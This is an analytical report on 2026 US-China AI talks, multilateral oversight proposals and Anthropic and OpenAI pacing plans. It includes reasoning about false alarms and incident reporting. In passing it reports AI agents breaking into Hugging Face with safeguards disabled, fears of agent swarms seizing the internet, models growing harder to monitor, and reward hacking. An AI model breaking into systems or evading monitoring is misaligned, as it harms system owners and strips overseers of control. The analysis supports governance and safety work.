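False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose A monitors 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. A's methods have a 90% chance of catching the violator and wrongly flag 1% of the others. A can then expect about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so each alarm has only an 8% chance of being real. For attacking after every alarm to be worthwhile, the benefit of stopping a real violation would have to be about 12 times the harm from an attack.

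If A can inspect first, and the inspection clears nine out of ten innocent sites but no guilty ones, the chance that a remaining suspect is guilty rises to almost half. The benefit of an attack would then need to be only about twice the harm. Inspecting first therefore makes a mistaken attack much less likely, as long as A has time to inspect and the accused state cannot block the inspection.

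## What governments have demanded and refused on frontier AI

Almost every plan for limiting AI depends on the United States and China being willing to negotiate. In 2026 the two governments held talks on AI for the first time in two years. They agreed to keep talking and to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither accepted a limit on the models its companies may build.

### The American position

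On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, explained why the United States would not pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that this reason depends on a prediction about China. Bessent did not promise that the United States would pause if China did. If China offered to cooperate, the administration might change its mind or find another reason to continue.

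Later that month, after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters more bluntly that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he did not want to "open it up" to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead. McGuire and Finke put the lead at only seven or eight months.

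Trump treats the United States' lead in AI as something to keep rather than as time it could use for a pause. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said in November, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI, not only systems that surpass people.

By Reddy's account, Trump also rejected international cooperation on AI at the UN General Assembly in September. But he agreed to a dialogue with China the same month, so he seems to object more to multilateral rules than to contact with a rival.

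To help the US stay ahead, the administration's Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips.

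American officials did make offers, but none would require an American developer to slow down. In May Bessent proposed a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Before the September summit, US officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

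Trump's tone softened after he met Xi again in November. He said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he announced "joint guardrails". Bessent described only one specific understanding, which requires a human to be involved in any decision to launch a major military operation but does not restrict how capable a model may be.

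### The Chinese position

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

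The next day a reporter asked Guo about the calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he answered that no single country or company could develop effective solutions on its own. He also said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, and mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before.

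Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, so his answers do not support Bessent's claim that China would refuse to pause, nor do they suggest that it would agree. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". That suggests some interest in safety measures, but it is not an offer to stop.

Guo also repeated China's long-standing demand that the United Nations be the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a change, Guo said that China still wanted this but was also willing to talk to Washington on the basis of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). One advantage of the UN for China is that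 the United States could not write the rules there alone.

China is committed to the UN but has also built an organisation of its own. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, began work in July 2026. At the launch Xi called for openness, which many observers took to mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He also said AI must always remain under human control. Some experts thought this meant China might restrict open-weight models if they caused security problems, but Xi did not say so.

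Xi made his main complaint about American policy at the September meeting, when he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He did not name export controls in that passage. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November chip rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

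The most detailed Chinese conditions appeared around the start of September in a post by the state broadcaster, CCTV. Many observers believed it signalled Beijing's terms for the coming talks, but it is not a government statement. The first condition was that the talks distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States show that any rules bind its own companies. CCTV argued that, before asking China to restrict model releases, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish the rules they follow and let third parties audit them.

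The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met most of the second condition. The government restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. The administration's framework for reviewing new models exempts Chinese open-weight models, so in one respect American models are treated more strictly than Chinese ones.

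This reading is generous, because the post asked for public rules, the administration has kept its framework secret, and the audits are more than a year away. The first condition may be harder to satisfy. Both governments could accept it and still disagree about every case, because a model that can break into foreign networks is both a security threat and a competitive advantage.

### What the September summit produced

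Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but preparations ran into September. On 20 September he and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for about eight hours and discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials continued to refer to AI.

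The announcement left out most of what the two sides would need to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for and what each government would have to tell the other.

Analysts writing for War on the Rocks (2026) class the arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid a conflict neither wants, because the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development. Such measures can expand over time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and dedicated centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in 2016 President Obama used the link to warn President Putin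 about interference in the American election. But governments can also easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, which would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

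Triolo also thinks each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials running the channel might not know of any to pass on.

Even a government that knows about an incident may prefer not to report it. Suppose that reporting an incident does the government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, while hiding it does 10 if the other side discovers the source. Reporting is then the better choice only if the government thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. A notification system therefore works better when each side can detect incidents for itself, but the agreement does nothing to improve detection. The channel is also of little use against deliberate attacks, because an attacker has no reason to announce them.

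### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

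Whether this was the promised exchange depends on what the White House meant. The Korea Times took the November deadline to refer to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The two governments kept to their schedule if a conversation between presidents counts, but there is no public record of an exchange between officials or technical experts.

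China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not report a similar session on AI, a definition of an incident, or a date for opening the channel. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

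### How refusals narrowed the agenda

The table separates what governments have said and done from what analysts believe about them.

| Subject | Official words and actions | Analysts' readings | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development | Trump refuses to brake; China has not answered directly | McGuire: China will refuse limits while it can catch up | No agreement |
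| Access to the other side's AI | Trump does not want to "open it up" | Cai Cuihong, a Chinese academic: China would reject reviews on terms set by the United States | No agreement |
| Chip export controls | The United States tightened them; China objected | Several American analysts want them kept out of safety talks | Dispute continues |
| Open-weight models | Xi calls for openness | MacCarthy and Schonander of Brookings: China would see pressure as an attempt to hold it back | No agreement |
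| Incident notices | Both governments accept them | War on the Rocks: a confidence-building measure | Channel agreed, details unpublished |

Agreeing on most of these subjects would require at least one side to give up something it had said it wanted to protect. A slowdown could reduce the United States' lead, and inspections could expose how it achieved that lead. Open-weight models are central to China's AI strategy. An incident notice, by contrast, contains only what the sender chooses to reveal and doesn't commit anyone to building less.

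This pattern fits prediction 2, that firm refusals raise the risk of no deal, because the two governments agreed only on a subject that their refusals did not cover. It also fits prediction 4, that parties resist inspection that would expose secrets. The evidence for prediction 4 is weaker because Trump was talking about sharing technology in general and nobody had publicly proposed a specific inspection.

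The governments have not published records of the negotiations, so the refusals may not explain the small agenda. Perhaps neither government wanted a limit. In Fearon's account, states that expect no deal may sign vague texts for political purposes, and both leaders gained a visible result from the summit without giving anything up. McGuire said after the September summit that its results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

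### Penalties and the use of force

In their published statements on the September talks, neither government mentioned automatic penalties for breaking AI rules, sabotage of AI projects, or military attacks on them. Guo did not mention them in his September remarks either. In these statements, then, neither government officially refused automatic penalties in an AI agreement or demanded that the other give up unilateral force.

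This silence is not surprising, because governments do not need to argue about penalties before they have agreed on a limit. It would be a mistake to infer their current positions from the Soviet position of 1946 or from China's objections to snapback sanctions on Iran. A negotiator can expect the question to come up if talks on limits ever begin, but cannot yet know what either government would accept. The 2026 talks therefore do not test prediction 6, that parties accept automatic penalties less readily.

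### The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

Three days before the White House summit, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation. It also calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

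The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

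Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the statement when it launched. Japan, South Korea and India had not signed either. The Netherlands, home of ASML, did sign, but two other countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain did not. None of the signatories has a frontier developer, so their leaders asked for rules that would mostly apply to other countries' companies.

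The proposed institution is much weaker than the council in the draft superintelligence agreement. The signatories do not ask for a limit on training or a general slowdown. They do not define the capability thresholds or say who would decide when a model has crossed one. States would meet if a model crossed a threshold, but the statement does not oblige them to act. The wording on verification is also cautious, since an institution that "enables" verification might send inspectors or might only develop methods for others to use.

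An advantage of asking for so little is that a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary meeting, whereas under some of the other designs it could lead to the loss of a data centre. Governments could therefore agree on imprecise thresholds for holding a meeting long before they could agree on thresholds for stopping a training run.

The American absence is consistent with Trump's rejection of international cooperation. China's absence is harder to explain, since the signatories want to build on the UN, which China calls the main channel. Beijing may have disliked the reference to verification or preferred its own organisation, but its September statements do not explain the absence.

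The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, warns that the two countries could settle definitions in their private dialogue and later present them to everyone else. It recommends that India try to influence what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" before that happens. India has joined neither the Call nor China's organisation, although it belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. India has long argued that AI governance must not make the gap between advanced countries and the rest permanent. The Call's signatories similarly asked for stronger oversight without unequal access to AI's benefits.

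### The American dispute over strategy

American analysts disagree about what the United States should try to get from talks with China. The table compares four proposals from 2026.

| Proposal | What the talks are for | Limits on AI | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Preparing for a later agreement | Only once the American lead is wide | Tighten them, outside the talks |
| R Street Institute | Managing crises and finding shared concerns | None that bind | Not discussed |
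| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchanging technical methods | None at first, and no bargaining over them | Keep them out of the talks |
| Center for American Progress | Exploring how to pace AI | Discuss them now | Do not let them take over the talks |

McGuire wants pressure on China to come before any agreement on limits. In McGuire's account, the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using dangerous models. As long as China thinks it can catch up, it has no reason to accept a limit that would preserve the gap. But if the gap were wide and growing, China would see American AI as a serious threat, and might accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones.

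McGuire considers two other ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen export controls and hope that China would behave responsibly after catching up, but McGuire thinks this would be a gamble on Chinese goodwill. It could also wait for a frightening accident. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but McGuire does not want to depend on a disaster that might be far worse.

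McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so tighter controls could have a large effect. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them or renting them through the cloud. The Commerce Department's November rules addressed cloud rental, so the administration has followed at least some of this advice. It is too early to tell whether China has become more willing to negotiate.

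The plan could fail on the American side, because a wider lead might make China more willing to accept limits but the United States less willing to offer them. Trump already cites the American lead as his reason not to slow down. McGuire might answer that a country with an 18-month lead could slow down more safely than one with an eight-month lead. That is true, but it matters only if the country's leaders want to slow down. Pressure on China also encourages it to develop its own chips.

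The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk with China but sign no agreements. It gives two examples. Japan abandoned the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty after the other members had spent years planning their navies around its limits on battleships. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

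R Street fears that a deal on AI would share the weaknesses of both treaties, because a lawful research programme looks the same from outside as an illegal one and AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure. It also questions whether the Treasury should lead the American side, since finance officials might agree to technical commitments they do not understand.

The two examples support a narrower conclusion than R Street draws. Japan left openly, so the other members could respond. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so it is a good argument against signing treaties that nobody can check, but not against all treaties. Verification researchers would reply that large numbers of chips are a rough equivalent of tonnage. R Street's argument is stronger for research that needs few chips, which those researchers also find hard to verify.

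In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the more modest proposal that technical experts from both countries share ways to test for and reduce a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not discuss China's open-weight policy or its access to American models. Both delegations would need specialists as well as senior officials, to avoid the mismatch between delegations at the 2024 talks.

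MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States and China to adopt AI safety measures because each sees the benefit for itself, not in return for anything. Their model is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made this policy conditional on the other's agreement.

Independent action of this kind avoids arguments about who goes first and whether anyone is cheating, but it cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. It should therefore work for better testing and security, which help a country whatever its rival does, but not for a pause that either side would take only if the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, and think red lines and restrictions on releases might be discussed later, once the two sides trust each other more.

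The Center for American Progress wanted pacing raised immediately. It argued that the talks required self-interest, not trust, since an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Before the summit it proposed five results: an emergency channel, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control. The governments agreed to the channel and to further talks, but did not announce a definition, a working group or a research commitment. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but the presidents did not issue the proposed joint statement.

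### Chinese replies

Chinese officials have not answered these four proposals by name, but their general statements conflict most clearly with McGuire's. A policy of maximum pressure resembles what Guo called confrontation and vicious competition. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times after the November chip rules that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

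Chinese academics have discussed the underlying arguments in more detail. The newsletter aisafetychina collected several of their views from around the time of the May summit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and stresses that these are not official policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that when each country seeks security through a technological lead, both may end up less secure. This argument directly challenges McGuire's plan, which relies on China becoming more cooperative because it feels more threatened.

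Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University takes a position closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's. Xiao calls a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and recommends narrow cooperation, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and communication about incidents. Xiao wants better communication partly because a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao would go further and have the two countries negotiate red lines that both could accept, starting with the use of AI in nuclear command systems.

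These experts also set conditions. Cai wants exchanges to be reciprocal and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into review systems the United States had designed alone. Cai would limit talks to high-risk subjects and include developing countries in global governance. According to an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, only China and the United States can lead other countries towards an effective system. That position is hard to reconcile with Cai's warning against a closed club of technological powers.

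Cai also warns governments against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services. The November rules on renting chips are an example. Bessent justified American restrictions, and the lead they protect, as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, while Chinese officials and commentators see such controls as an attempt to hold their country back. Until the two governments agree on which restrictions serve security and which serve competition, they will struggle to meet even the first condition in the CCTV post.

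## What AI developers have offered and under what conditions

The US and Chinese governments have not accepted any limit on frontier models, but two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have proposed several. During 2026, both companies moved from general statements towards rules they want every frontier developer to follow. They also slowed some of their own work without waiting for their rivals.

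### From a promise to a conditional offer

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. In June, in *When AI builds itself*, it made a conditional offer to slow down or pause. It acknowledged that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but thought this would only change which company was ahead.

No rival could take up the June offer immediately, because the verification systems it required did not exist. Anthropic promised to research and help build them. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work, but added that such systems took decades to build and that there would not be that much time with AI.

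Other developers' safety policies also refer to rivals' actions, but with the opposite effect. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warns in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

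The June offer would give Anthropic a reason to slow down if a rival were careful, whereas the OpenAI clause allows OpenAI to be less careful if a rival is careless. If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, safeguards could weaken towards the level of the least careful company, much as contributions fall in a public goods game when players only partly match one another. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's would slow this decline but not prevent it.

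The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, requested the means to slow down but did not promise to do so. It left the government to work out what would trigger a slowdown and who would check it.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the employees' phrase and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

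Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The agents in the July incident also ran with their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. But the argument for slowing down does not depend on the forecast, since AI-driven progress could outpace safety work even if no swarm attacked the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

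1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

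Anthropic committed unconditionally to the first step and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The other two steps depend on agreements that do not yet exist. Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical capability levels, but he did not propose halting training.

An Anthropic co-founder wanted companies to begin setting voluntary standards while legislators worked on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he thought regulation would be most effective because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate.

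Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would make it harder for criminals to misuse, but would not address Amodei's first concern, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

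### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
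- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation. It could still use the model for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
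- **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The proposal fills several gaps in the June offer. The trigger is now a model's capability, tests and resident evaluators provide the proof, and a qualified government agency sets the thresholds, for which Amodei suggested no values. A similar plan that Anthropic published in June contained more figures. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covered developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have had 15 days to report a serious security incident.

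The November principles are in substance if-then commitments like those Karnofsky described in 2024, except that a regulator instead of the developer would decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They would bind all American frontier developers at once, so none would have to trust the others to join, but they would not bind Chinese developers.

Amodei opposed a pause more strongly in November than Anthropic had in June. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

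Only the first of these reasons depends on what other countries do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would not. The June offer concerned a temporary pause, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but a rival reading both could reasonably doubt that Anthropic would still accept a joint pause.

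### The place of export controls

Amodei did not offer to relax export controls in return for Chinese restraint. In September he argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In November he asked Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment by passing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wanted to block China's remote access to data centres and stop its companies from training models on the outputs of American models.

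In this plan, export controls would slow China down so that American laboratories could wait without losing as much of their lead. Amodei wrote that these laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 90-day wait could delay their progress by at most about three months, so two waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their usual pace. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could go on working with older models.

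This approach makes the third step harder. Anthropic's June offer depended on laboratories in several countries, which in practice meant China, and China objects to the chip controls. Anthropic also argued, in an essay on American and Chinese AI in 2028, that democracies must lead in developing AI. Beijing might see an offer to pace AI on these terms as a request to accept second place. McGuire would answer that pressure has to come first, but Amodei's domestic rules do not depend on whether the pressure works.

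### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

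NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they improve. The company also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

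OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year, backed by an international authority that could inspect them. OpenAI's 2026 proposal is more specific about measurement but less specific about enforcement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

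OpenAI wants shared standards partly so that careful companies do not fall behind. This is the reasoning of a developer that would accept limits if others did, but its proposal does not commit OpenAI to stopping at a particular level on that condition, and OpenAI has not yet named a level.

### How to measure capability

Developers cannot keep to a common limit unless they measure the same thing. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Most developers keep such figures secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

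The scores are logarithms, and lower is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that could solve long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms averaged over pieces of text, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%.

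On 4 December Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied with the equivalent figures for Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that this measure, also called pretraining loss, doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss.

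ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. The last column shows each model's score on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

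A simple compute cap might also miss dangerous models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. The strict caps that verification researchers discuss include 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The lower cap could stop nearly all frontier development, while the higher one could stop almost none.

Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors, and a wait before developers use a new model to build its successor.

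Pachocki's concessions narrow the dispute. He acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI would use them alongside other tests. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because the company measures them on its private code. A neutral party could keep a shared sample of text hidden from the developers, which might solve that problem but not the one Kaplan raised.

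To verify the measures both companies want, a government would need inspectors with access to the models themselves, because counting chips from outside would not be enough. Embedded evaluators could do this work in American companies, but a similar arrangement in China would require Beijing to let foreigners, or at least people foreigners trusted, into its laboratories.

The table sets out what each offer would require.

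| Offer in 2026 | Trigger | Proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Others near the frontier slow or pause | Verification systems that did not yet exist | Not stated |
| Employees, July | Left to government | Left to government | Governments |
| Amodei, September, step 1 | None | Evaluators inside the company | The company chooses whom to admit |
| Amodei, September, steps 2 and 3 | An agreement among companies or states | Evaluators for companies; undecided for states | Not settled |
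| Amodei, November | A model's capability | Tests, audits and evaluators | A government agency |
| OpenAI, November | A capability threshold | Evidence of adequate safeguards | Not settled |

### What the companies have done

Making a proposal requires little of a company, so prediction 5 is about what the companies have given up. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving over 100 more.

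Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work had not made enough progress by January.

Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. This is shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. A company has a reason to choose a short wait if it expects its rivals not to wait, so the gap roughly indicates how much Anthropic's restraint depends on theirs. According to Diario TI, Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

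Faster progress can offset such delays. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a new generation of models used to take 12 months and now takes six, a six-week delay would extend that to seven and a half months and a 90-day halt to about nine, both still shorter than the original 12.

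OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after the break-in OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, slowed other development and suspended work on its next-generation Astra model.

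OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of willingness to cooperate than Anthropic's delay, assuming Amodei is right about why Anthropic delayed. A company that has lost control of its agents has good reasons to stop whether or not it favours a joint slowdown. Both companies also benefit from better security, since stolen models would help their competitors.

Embedding evaluators may be the most informative step, because it makes later cheating easier to notice. Both companies have started to let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given them the full access an employee would have, in order to protect intellectual property. Anthropic similarly removed much of the evidence from METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's development. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

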